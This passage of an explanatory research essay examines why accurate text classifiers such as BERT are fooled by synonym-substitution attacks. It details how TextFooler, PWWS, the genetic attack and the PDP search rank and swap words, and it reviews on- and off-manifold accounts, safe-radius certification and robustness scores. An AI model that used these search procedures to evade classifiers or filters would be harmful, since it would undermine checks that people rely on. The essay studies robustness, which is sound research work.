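# Why language models that generalise well still fall to word-substitution attacks: the on-manifold account

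## Word-substitution attacks and the puzzle they pose

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and for each text they output a confidence score for every label. In the late 2010s researchers found that even very accurate classifiers of this kind mislabel texts when someone replaces a few words with near-synonyms.

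In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 25,000 film reviews from IMDb, each labelled positive or negative. Its test accuracy, the share of reviews it labelled correctly in a separate set not used in training, was about 90%. The network correctly labelled one review as negative, with 78% confidence. That review begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors".

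Test accuracy gives an estimate of a classifier's generalisation error, which is the probability that it mislabels a new text drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If F is the classifier, X a new text and y its correct label, the generalisation error is Pr[F(X) ≠ y]. (The term can also refer to a single such mistake.) A test accuracy of 90% puts the error at around 10%. This estimate holds for further IMDb reviews of the same kind, but not necessarily for tweets or for reviews that somebody has doctored.

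Alzantot and colleagues then edited the review, changing "terrible" to "horrific" in two places and to "horrifying" in the third, "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters". The network now labelled the review positive, with 59.8% confidence, though it was still clearly negative. The edited review is an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model gets it wrong even though the correct label has not changed. A word-substitution attack searches for such examples by replacing words with others that are meant to keep the meaning.

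### How the attacks work

In the usual set-up, called black-box, the attacker cannot see the network's parameters or training data and can only submit texts and read the confidence scores. Each position in the text has a candidate set, which contains the original word and the words allowed to replace it. Candidate sets come from a thesaurus or from a table of word embeddings (the vectors a model uses to represent words) in which synonyms lie close together.

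A simple version of the search deletes each word in turn, resubmits the text and records how far the classifier's confidence in the right label drops. The larger the drop, the more the prediction depends on that word. The search then takes the word with the largest drop and tries each candidate replacement. If one changes the predicted label, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise, the search keeps the replacement that lowered the confidence most and moves to the word with the next largest drop.

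Four attacks from 2018 to 2020 became standard. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of 60 altered copies of a text and makes new copies by mixing words from the more promising ones. It fooled their IMDb network on 97% of the reviews they tried. PWWS, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and orders the swaps by how important the original word is and how much damage its best replacement does. TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), follows the delete-and-rank procedure just described and rejects candidates that are the wrong part of speech or that, as scored by a separate model, move the sentence too far from its original meaning. BERT-Attack, from *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues,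 2020), gets its replacements from the language model BERT so that they fit the surrounding words.

BERT is also the main victim in this literature. Google released it in 2018. It learned general English by predicting hidden words in a very large body of text, and a further round of training on labelled examples, known as fine-tuning, turns it into a classifier. Li and colleagues set three of the attacks side by side on a BERT classifier that labelled 90.9% of IMDb reviews correctly before any attack:

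| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

The ranking in this table may not be reliable. The genetic attack was tested on only 50 reviews, against 1,000 for the other two, and the attacks also differ in what they accept as a synonym. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) gave the genetic attack and TextFooler the same rules and found that the genetic search was more successful. TextFooler's apparent lead came from laxer rules, and they found that its swaps often change the meaning.

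The search for which words to replace matters much more than the synonyms do. Jin and colleagues tested this by removing only the ranking from TextFooler, so that the attack picked the words to replace at random. BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews fell from 86.0% to 68.3%. With the ranking restored and the same share of words changed, it fell to 11.5%.

These attacks are old by the standards of the field, and BERT is several generations behind current language models, but researchers still use the attacks as tests. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on graphs with text attached, uses TextFooler as its main word-level attack and PWWS as one of the comparisons. *S-GBT* (2026) adds to a long line of defences that aim to guarantee robustness against word substitution. The range of targets has also grown to include large language models that classify a text from a prompt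 alone, with no training for the task, as in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025).

Retests of TextFooler against BERT vary in value. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) fooled BERT on 45 of 48 film-review sentences. But those 48 were the only sentences out of 100 that their BERT had classified correctly before the attack, which is about chance on a task with two labels. The result is therefore weak evidence about the more interesting case, a model that does well until it is attacked.

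### The space of altered texts

For a text X and a position p in it, the candidate set S(X,p) contains the words an attacker can choose from at that position. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same notation and illustrates it with a review in which "films" may become "movies", "made" may become "delivered" and "best" may become "better". The candidate set at the position of "films" would thus contain "films", "movies" and any other words the rules allow.

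The perturbation space Ω(X) is the set of all texts that result from choosing one candidate at each position. Since the choices are independent, its size is the product of the sizes of the candidate sets:

|Ω(X)| = |S(X,p₁)| × |S(X,p₂)| × … × |S(X,pₘ)|

where p₁ to pₘ are the positions at which the attacker may make a change. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, keep the five closest synonyms for each position, which together with the original word makes six options. A short sentence with ten such positions then has 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 versions, one of them the original.

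A fast computer could check sixty million texts, given enough time, but a whole review has far more versions because each further position multiplies the total. Jia and colleagues, using somewhat different candidate sets, counted a median of 10³¹ possible versions for an IMDb review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. At a million texts a second, checking every version of the median review would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, whereas an attack checks only a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

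Attackers also want to change as little as possible, so the space needs a measure of distance. The usual one is the number of words that differ, called the L₀ distance. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the original sentence is a complaint about characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler replaced these words with "engineered circumstances" and "fully", a distance of three. Morris and colleagues give an example at distance one. BERT correctly classified a review with the advice to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

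Ω_r(X) denotes the texts in the perturbation space within distance r of the original, meaning those with at most r words changed. For the ten-position sentence, the number of versions at distance exactly k is the number of ways to pick k positions out of ten, times 5ᵏ, since each position has five replacements. Counting the original, that gives 51 texts within distance one, 1,176 within distance two and 16,176 within distance three. But more than three quarters of the 60 million versions differ from the original in eight or more words.

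If y* is the correct label of X, an attack succeeds when it finds a text X′ in Ω(X) with F(X′) ≠ y*. Yang and colleagues define an adversarial example as such an X′. The definition doesn't separately require that the correct label of X′ still be y*, because the candidate sets are stipulated to contain only words that leave the meaning unchanged. Whether real candidate sets meet this condition is a disputed empirical question.

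### The puzzle

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDb, and it labelled 92.27% of the 25,000 test reviews correctly. The sampling error on that figure is only about a third of a percentage point either way, so the model almost certainly does well on reviews of this kind. They then used their own search algorithm to attack 1,000 reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and the attack succeeded on 899 of them. It changed about four and a half words per review on average, in a dataset where the average review has 215 words.

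Together, the two figures mean that BERT classifies about 92 of every hundred reviews correctly without the attack and about 9 with it. The drop is not limited to film reviews. Jin and colleagues had already used an attack to reduce BERT's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 94.2% to 12.5%.

These figures do not conflict, because test accuracy is measured on randomly chosen reviews, while the attack's success rate depends on the worst text that a thorough search can find near each review. The combination is still puzzling. BERT mislabels about one review in thirteen, yet nine in ten of the reviews it labels correctly have a mislabelled neighbour a few synonyms away. If those neighbours are ordinary texts, it is hard to see why the test set contained so few of them. If they are not, something must distinguish them from ordinary texts, and replacing "film" with "films" seems too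 small a change to do that.

There are two candidate answers, and they disagree about what kind of text the attack finds.

On the off-manifold account, the altered texts are unlike natural text. Natural data are assumed to lie on a low-dimensional set within the space of all possible inputs, called the data manifold, and the altered texts lie outside it. Test accuracy measures the classifier's behaviour only on natural text, so it would not be surprising if accuracy collapsed outside the manifold.

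According to the on-manifold account, the altered texts are natural ones that a reviewer could have written, and the classifier gets them wrong. This would make them ordinary generalisation errors, of a kind that rarely comes up in random use but that a search finds quickly.

Both answers were applied to images before text. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) argued for the off-manifold answer for text, based on the embeddings that language models compute for whole passages. Yang and colleagues proposed the on-manifold answer for word substitutions. They built on *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, in which Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argued that adversarial images that stay on the manifold are generalisation errors, but also found that adversarial images normally leave it.

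Before Yang and colleagues, *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) had described a way to search for adversarial examples among natural inputs by staying within the data manifold. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, presents this method as one for sentences as well as images. Yang and colleagues added the claim that common synonym attacks also produce examples on the manifold, although these attacks do not try to model it.

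According to a note on the first page of their paper, Yang and colleagues finished the work in January 2021 but made it public only in January 2022 because of the review cycle. They published it in 2023 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. By their dating, the on-manifold explanation is nearly two years older than Nguyen and Luu's paper, which came out in November 2022.

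## What it means for an adversarial example to be on or off the data manifold

Both answers depend on the idea of a data manifold, which is easiest to see with pictures. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. Each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a picture is a list of 784 numbers, or one point in a space of 784 dimensions. Most points in that space look like static, and choosing the numbers at random is extremely unlikely to produce a recognisable digit.

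Real digits also differ in only a few ways. A 7 can lean further, sit lower or have a thicker stroke, and each small change like this gives another 7, but brightening forty scattered background pixels gives an image that no pen would make. The real pictures therefore form something like a thin surface inside the large space, just as the Earth's surface has two dimensions but lies in three-dimensional space. A manifold is, roughly, a smooth surface with any number of dimensions, and the one formed by the real pictures is called the data manifold.

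Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, used three methods to estimate the number of dimensions of the data manifold. The estimates ranged from 13 to 38 for MNIST and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. The estimates for each dataset differ by about a factor of three, but even the highest, 38 for MNIST, is only about a twentieth of the number of pixel values in an image.

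An on-manifold adversarial example lies on this surface, so the data distribution could have produced it. An off-manifold adversarial example lies outside it.

### The view that adversarial images leave the manifold

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gave an early version of the off-manifold view. It concerns the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with one predicted label from inputs with another. In a simple picture, the natural data are dots on a sheet of paper held in mid-air, with one class on the left half and the other on the right. The boundary is a second sheet that cuts through the paper along the line between the classes. If the second sheet stands upright, most dots are far from it. If it tilts around that line until it lies almost flat against the paper, it still cuts the paper along the same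 line, so every dot keeps its predicted label and test accuracy stays the same. But the boundary is now just above or below every dot, so a tiny step off the paper can cross it.

Tanay and Griffin showed that, for linear classifiers, such tilting can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without hurting accuracy. Random noise rarely does harm because in hundreds of dimensions it rarely points towards the boundary, whereas an attack searches for that direction.

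Tanay and Griffin offered this in place of an older suggestion by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who were among the first to describe adversarial images, in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that there are pockets of error so improbable that a test set never hits one, yet scattered so densely that every test image has one nearby. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained how training would create such pockets. The on-manifold account in some ways returns to the idea of pockets.

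Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found errors on a manifold that they knew exactly. Their data were points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and they trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran an attack that returned the point to its sphere after every step, so it could only end at a valid data point, and still found mistakes. On the inner sphere, these mistakes were on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

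*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues in reply that an idealised model would make no such errors if it had the right symmetry built in, which here means that rotating a point never moves it to the other sphere. That seems correct, but the networks people actually attack have to learn most of their symmetries from examples.

### A definition that protects the label

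Stutz and colleagues wanted to separate on-manifold from off-manifold adversarial examples in images. They assumed that a few latent (unobserved) variables, z, govern how each image is generated. The data distribution is then p(x,y|z), the probability of getting image x with label y when the latent variables have the values z. Small changes in z move the image along the manifold.

In the FONTS dataset, the latent variables z are known. The dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, and a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts. z consists of the letter, the typeface and six numbers that specify the transformation. The manifold is the set of all images the program can draw.

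For a picture x with correct label y, Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed version x̃ such that

F(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y|x̃) > p(y′|x̃) for every other label y′.

The classifier F mislabels x̃, although y is still the most probable label for it. The probabilities are those of the true data distribution, not the classifier's confidence. They are defined only where x̃ has a nonzero probability of occurring, so the definition requires x̃ to be on the manifold.

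The condition on the label is needed because a path along the manifold can lead from one class into another. Slowly closing the lower loop of a handwritten 5 can turn it into a 6, and every picture along the way might be one a person could have drawn. At some point the picture becomes a 6, and a classifier is then right to label it "6".

Stutz and colleagues used the condition to dispute a well-known claim by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, who had constructed a dataset on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras's construction lets the attacker move an input to a point where the other label is more probable. By the definition above, that input now belongs to the other class, so a classifier is right to change its answer.

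### Searching in latent space

An ordinary attack on an image x changes the pixels directly. It searches for a change δ that maximises L(F(x + δ), y), where F is the classifier, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. In most of these experiments, no pixel could change by more than 0.3.

Stutz and colleagues stayed on the manifold by searching over latent variables, so that every picture they tried came out of a decoder, a program or network that turns latent values into a picture. Their attack starts from the latent values z of the original picture, adds a small change ζ, decodes the result and measures the classifier's loss on it. It then adjusts ζ to maximise L(F(dec(z + ζ)), y), where F is the classifier, L is the loss and y is the label, with no component of ζ larger than 0.3.

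On FONTS, the decoder is the drawing program. No such program exists for the other three datasets, which are EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the classifier sorted into male and female). For these, the researchers trained a separate generative network on the pictures of each class and used its decoder. They did this so that the decoder for 5s, for example, would draw only 5s, to try to meet the condition on the label.

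They also measured how far ordinary adversarial images were from the manifold. On FONTS, they held the letter and typeface fixed, searched for the latent values whose decoded image was closest to the adversarial image, and took the remaining difference as its distance to the manifold. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours in the data.

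### What the attacks found

The ordinary adversarial images were off the manifold. On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the same as the size of the change. This happens when the change is almost perpendicular to the manifold. The result was the same on EMNIST.

The right angle is not very surprising, because in 784 dimensions almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a surface with a handful of dimensions. Even with the 50-dimensional approximation for EMNIST, removing the part of a random change that lies along the surface would leave about 97% of its length. The measurement shows that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but it doesn't show that they target the perpendicular direction.

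Stutz and colleagues give a reason why adversarial examples might leave the manifold. Suppose training has made the loss constant, and close to zero, on the manifold around x. Then a small step along the manifold doesn't change the loss, so the slope in those directions is zero. Any remaining slope must be perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that climbs the slope moves in that direction. This is a strong premise, though, because it would rule out any on-manifold adversarial examples near x.

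Stutz and colleagues found some on-manifold adversarial examples by searching a latent space, although these were much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. The ordinary attacks added what looked like noise to an image, while the latent search removed features such as the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

The researchers then trained five classifiers for each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 pictures, and compared test error with each attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack caused the classifier to get wrong. As test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed.

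A ceiling on the success rate is probably not the whole reason that more training data barely affected ordinary attacks. The rate stayed near 100% for one type of network, but it was also flat for other attacks that succeeded less often. The contrast between on-manifold and ordinary attacks is also better evidence than the correlation alone, because more training data would be expected to improve many things at once, yet it barely changed how often ordinary attacks succeeded.

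If on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes, training on them should improve accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this by running the latent search during training and teaching the classifier the correct label for each picture the search found. On FONTS, this clearly lowered test error, especially when training pictures were few. Training on standard adversarial images made the task harder, and the classifier needed roughly one and a half to two times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

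These results weakened where the researchers had to approximate the manifold. The gain from on-manifold training was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST, where the link between test error and attack success was also weaker. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold examples were not very realistic, and the gain again shrank. When the researchers replaced the separate decoders with a single one for all classes, some examples crossed into another class, and training on them slightly reduced accuracy. The strongest support for the claims therefore comes from FONTS, an artificial dataset.

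### From possible input to generalisation error

Stutz and colleagues infer that on-manifold adversarial examples "are merely generalization errors", because they have non-zero probability under the data distribution. Yang and colleagues later applied this inference to synonyms.

An on-manifold adversarial example x̃ is an input that the data distribution could produce, so it could appear in a test set. Its correct label is still y, by the condition on the label, but the classifier gives it a different one, which would count as a mistake in the test. So x̃ belongs to the set of inputs whose total probability is the classifier's generalisation error.

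(Strictly speaking, a single point on a continuous surface has probability zero. The argument needs a small patch of the manifold around x̃ on which the correct label and the classifier's wrong answer both stay the same, and the patch as a whole has a probability above zero.)

No test set, however large, would contain an off-manifold adversarial example, so a classifier could have an error rate of exactly zero even if such examples surrounded every picture.

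The inference is sound, given the definition, but "merely" can mislead. Gilmer and colleagues' network had an error rate too low to measure with 20 million samples, yet an attack could still find its errors. Even if adversarial examples are generalisation errors, an accurate classifier may still have many of them within an attacker's reach.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes the relation more exact in a simplified mathematical setting where attacks must preserve the true label. The share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under attack approaches its ordinary generalisation error as the permitted change shrinks to zero, and rises to one as the permitted change grows.

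### Later work on images

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the central experiments on richer pictures. They trained a generative network on photographs from ten broad categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and replaced every photograph with the closest picture the network could draw. This gave them varied, fairly natural images that lay exactly on a known manifold. They then trained classifiers in four ways and attacked each through the pixels and through the latent space:

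| Classifier trained on | Accuracy without attack | Under pixel attack | Under on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel-attack pictures | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On-manifold attack pictures | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both kinds of attack picture | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

On-manifold training raised accuracy, as Stutz and colleagues had found, but gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. On-manifold and pixel attacks seem to exploit largely separate weaknesses.

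The first row is the most relevant to the puzzle about text. A classifier that was right on three pictures in four was wrong on nearly all of them after a small change that kept them on the manifold. This resembles BERT's collapse on film reviews, although BERT started from a much higher accuracy. However, Lin and colleagues relied on the latent change being small to keep each picture's label the same.

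Other work supports the view that ordinary attacks go off the manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the manifold, then makes shallow dents in the boundary to put each training image on the correct side. In examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they split adversarial changes into a part along an approximated manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the label, while the part along the manifold had barely any effect. Attacks confined to the manifold needed larger changes that looked meaningful, such as reshaping a plane's wings to make it look more like a bird.

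Haldar and colleagues proved a related result for simple two-layer networks, under assumptions about how the data cluster. Some of a network's weights respond to directions in which natural pictures of a class never vary. On natural data these weights only add a constant, so they don't reduce accuracy, but an attacker can use them to change the network's output by moving the picture in those directions. The more such directions, the smaller the change an attacker needs.

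Haldar and colleagues use their terms differently from Stutz and colleagues in one respect. Haldar and colleagues describe on-manifold attacks as changes that people can see and that would tend to mislead a person too, whereas Stutz and colleagues don't count a picture as an adversarial example if its true label has changed.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, disputed the off-manifold view. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 3.41% under their latent attack and 5.39% under a pixel attack. On MNIST, the pixel attack lowered accuracy further, to 3.92%, compared with 10.74% for the latent attack. These comparisons are hard to interpret because limits on latent and pixel changes have no common scale.

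In a second, fairer experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave both attacks the same limit in pixel space. They confined one to the 500 directions in which the training pictures vary most and the other to the 500 in which the pictures vary least. Accuracy fell to 12% under the first attack and 22% under the second. But 500 directions is a very generous allowance for the manifold, since estimates of its dimension for CIFAR-10 range from 9 to 32. The finding also conflicts less with that of Stutz and colleagues than it seems to, because they measured where an unrestricted attack goes, while Xiao and colleagues measured how well a restricted attack works.

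Researchers remain divided in 2026. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) still describes ordinary gradient attacks as drifting off the image manifold, and *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks on models combining images and text push embeddings into directions that clean data rarely use. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) also found a benefit from on-manifold training, which helped a detector of AI-generated images generalise better than training on pixel attacks did.

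In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the whole region of pictures that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this region extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while the natural pictures of a class varied in about 10 to 20. These regions are so large that almost any picture is close to one belonging to a wrong class, and nearly every picture in them looks like noise to a person. This fits the off-manifold view well, but Salvatore and colleagues write that leaving the manifold cannot be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues had found adversarial examples on it.

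Checking the label is still difficult, even with better image generators. *NatADiff* (2025) describes a way to make natural-looking adversarial images with a modern generator. In plots of their embeddings, these images clustered between images of the true class and images of the attacker's target class. The correct label is least certain in that region, and if people would also give an image the target label, the classifier has not made an error.

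## Counting the substitutions that fool a model

The on-manifold account needs two things to be true of BERT and its film reviews. Almost every review must have a mislabelled version close by, and such versions must be rare enough that ordinary use seldom produces one. Yang and colleagues measured both. They distinguish four questions about a text X and its altered versions:

- Does any altered version fool the classifier?
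- How few swaps are enough to fool it?
- Can one prove that no version within a given number of swaps fools it?
- How many of the altered versions fool it?

Most attack papers deal only with existence. A single fooling text settles that question, and anyone can check it by running the classifier. A failed attack settles nothing, because the search may have missed something. Counting is the hardest of the four, since an exact count would also reveal whether any fooling text exists. (In the terms of complexity theory, finding an adversarial example is in NP, finding the smallest one is NP-hard, proving absence is in coNP and counting is #P-hard.)

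We also learn little about how often a classifier fails from knowing that some version of a review fools it. An attack on a review counts as one success whether only one of 10³¹ versions fools the model or half of them do.

### How many swaps a review can withstand

A number r is a safe radius for a text X if the classifier correctly labels every text in Ω_r(X), the set of versions of X with at most r words changed. The largest such r is the maximum safe radius, R. If a classifier correctly labels a review after every one-word or two-word change but mislabels it after some three-word change, then R is 2.

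The idea is slightly older than Yang and colleagues' paper. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured the radius as the distance in embedding space from the text to the nearest point where the predicted label changes. Counting words is cruder but much easier to interpret. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan) also counts words.

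Computing R exactly is too slow for most long texts, so Yang and colleagues trap it between two bounds. An attack supplies the upper bound. If someone finds an adversarial example with four swaps, R can be at most 3. The fewer swaps the attack needs, the tighter this bound becomes, which is why Yang and colleagues wrote a search designed to change as few words as possible. They call it pseudo-dynamic programming, or PDP, and it repeats these steps:

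1. Try the candidate words at each position not yet used, and pick the position where the best candidate most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
2. Copy every text kept so far, once for each candidate word at that position, including the original word.
3. Stop if one of the copies fools the classifier with no more than a quarter of its words changed.
4. Otherwise keep the K copies with the lowest confidence in the correct label, and go back to the first step.

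TextFooler carries only one text forward, so it loses any swap that looks mediocre alone but works well in combination. PDP keeps several texts. Each round adds at most one changed word to a text, so an attack that succeeds early has changed few words. But PDP discards most of the texts along the way, so it can miss the adversarial example with the fewest changes.

Yang and colleagues compared the PDP search with TextFooler and with SemPSO, another attack from 2020, using the same candidate words and the same limits. PDP succeeded on 899 of 1,000 IMDb reviews, changing 4.52 words on average, while SemPSO succeeded on 871 and TextFooler on 714. On 498 reviews, PDP needed fewer swaps than either of the other two. An upper bound therefore depends heavily on the attack used to find it. TextFooler failed on 286 reviews, and PDP must have succeeded on at least 185 of those.

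Proving the lower bound means showing that no text in Ω_r(X) fools the classifier. Yang and colleagues do this by brute force. A program generates every text in Ω_r(X), runs the classifier on each and stops at the first mistake. If it checks them all without finding a mistake, r is a safe radius.

This is hopeless for the full perturbation space but feasible when r is small. Suppose the text has m positions where words can change and no candidate set has more than v words. There are C(m,r) ways to choose r positions out of m, and at most vʳ ways to fill them. Each candidate set includes the original word, so these fillings also cover the texts with fewer than r changes. That gives

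|Ω_r(X)| ≤ C(m,r) × vʳ ≤ (mv)ʳ

For a fixed r, the bound is a polynomial in m. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the bound by 2ʳ but squares the size of the full space.

Polynomial growth can still produce very large numbers. A review with 200 replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 1,000 versions with exactly one swap, about 500,000 with two, 164 million with three and 40 billion with four. Growth is also polynomial only while r stays fixed. If r is a quarter of the text's length, the number of versions grows exponentially with that length.

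Yang and colleagues ran this program on 200 randomly chosen test texts per dataset. The table gives the results for BERT on IMDb and on MR, a dataset of one-sentence film reviews:

| Swaps allowed | IMDb reviews certified | Average time per certified IMDb review | MR sentences certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.34% | 3 seconds | 80.00% |
| 2 | 74.09% | 4 minutes | 60.00% |
| 3 | 61.52% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 43.50% |
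| 4 | not reported | too slow | 32.50% |

So BERT withstands every combination of up to three swaps on about six IMDb reviews in ten, and at least one such combination fools it on the rest. PDP failed to fool BERT on only about a tenth of reviews, so roughly half are provably safe against three swaps but fall to some larger number. That estimate is rough because the two experiments used different samples. The certification sample is also small, with a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. Its exact size is unclear, since 61.52% of 200 reviews would be 123.04 reviews.

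A single substitution is more likely to fool a model when the text is short. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) reports that a significant portion of the adversarial examples from existing attacks change only one word. In Yang and colleagues' results, one swap was enough for 13% of IMDb reviews, 20% of MR sentences and 71% of SNLI texts. In SNLI, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the attacker may alter only the second sentence, which has eight words on average. However, a near-synonym can also more easily change the right answer in SNLI.

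A common, faster way to certify a text, used by Jia and colleagues, is to draw a continuous region around the embeddings of the candidate words and try to prove that no point inside it changes the label. Yang and colleagues point out that such a region also contains vectors that don't correspond to any word. If the classifier fails on one of those vectors, the method can't certify the text, even if the classifier handles every real substitution correctly. Enumeration avoids this problem, but it takes so much computation that it is limited to a handful of swaps.

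### The share of altered texts that fool it

The safe radius stops at the first fooling text and gives no information about how many others lie beyond it. To fill that gap, Yang and colleagues define a robustness score:

PR = (number of texts X′ in Ω_r(X) with F(X′) = y*) / |Ω_r(X)|

Here F is the classifier and y* is the correct label of X. PR is the share of texts within r swaps that F still labels correctly, so 1 − PR is the share that are adversarial examples. PR equals 1 exactly when r is a safe radius.

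Ω_r(X) contains too many texts to check them all, but the share that the classifier labels correctly is easy to estimate from a random sample. We draw N texts from Ω_r(X), giving each text the same chance, and compute the fraction labelled correctly. Each draw is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability PR.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average of N independent tosses is likely to stray from the true probability. If ε is the largest error one is willing to accept, then

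Pr(|estimate − PR| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

To keep the chance of a larger error below some small number δ, it is enough to make the right-hand side no larger than δ. Dividing 2e^(−2Nε²) ≤ δ by two and taking logarithms gives −2Nε² ≤ ln(δ/2), and therefore

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Yang and colleagues chose ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005. The numerator is ln(400), about 5.99, and the denominator is 2 × 0.025² = 0.00125, so about 4,800 samples are enough, and they used 5,000.

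The formula doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation space, so five thousand draws give the same guarantee for a review with 10³¹ versions as for a sentence with a million. But the guarantee applies to one text at a time. Across 1,000 texts, we could expect up to five estimates to be off by more than 0.025.

For each position, Yang and colleagues chose the five synonyms whose embeddings were most similar to the original word's. They took these synonyms from HowNet, a lexical database that describes each word through basic units of meaning. They set r at 25% of the text's length, because most attacks stop there, and estimated PR for 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset.

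For BERT on IMDb, 90.66% of reviews had an estimated PR above 0.9. On MR the figure was 90.97%.

PDP fooled BERT on 89.9% of reviews, but on 90.66% of reviews a random choice of synonyms would fail to fool it more than nine times in ten. If both percentages hold for the same population of reviews, at least 80% of reviews are in both groups. So almost every review has a version close to it that fools BERT, but such versions usually make up a small part of the review's perturbation space.

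The threshold of 0.9 is lenient, though. A review can pass it even if BERT mislabels almost 10% of its altered versions, which is higher than BERT's 7.73% error rate on new, unaltered reviews. So mistakes near a review that scores just above 0.9 may be no rarer than mistakes in general. Yang and colleagues plot the scores, and most are close to the maximum, which is better evidence of rarity, but they don't report how many reviews pass a stricter threshold such as 0.99.

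The figure may also include reviews that BERT mislabelled before any words were changed. PDP attacked only reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, but the 2022 version of the paper doesn't say whether the PR sample had the same restriction. A review that BERT mislabels from the start will usually have a low PR, because most of its altered versions will get the same wrong label. If the sample included such reviews, they could account for most of the 9.34% that scored below 0.9. In that case, nearly all the correctly labelled reviews, up to about 98%, would score above 0.9.

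The MR result suggests that Yang and colleagues left misclassified sentences out of the sample. BERT labelled only 89.60% of MR sentences correctly, so if the sample had included its mistakes, the share of sentences above 0.9 would probably have been no higher than that. The actual share was 90.97%, although a few borderline sentences could also explain the difference.

### Most random versions are heavily altered

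PR gives every text in Ω_r(X) equal weight, and there are far more ways to change many words than to change few. As an illustration, return to the sentence with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each, and let r be 5:

| Words changed | Number of texts | Share of Ω₅(X) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 1,125 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 131,250 | 14.0% |
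| 5 | 787,500 | 84.2% |

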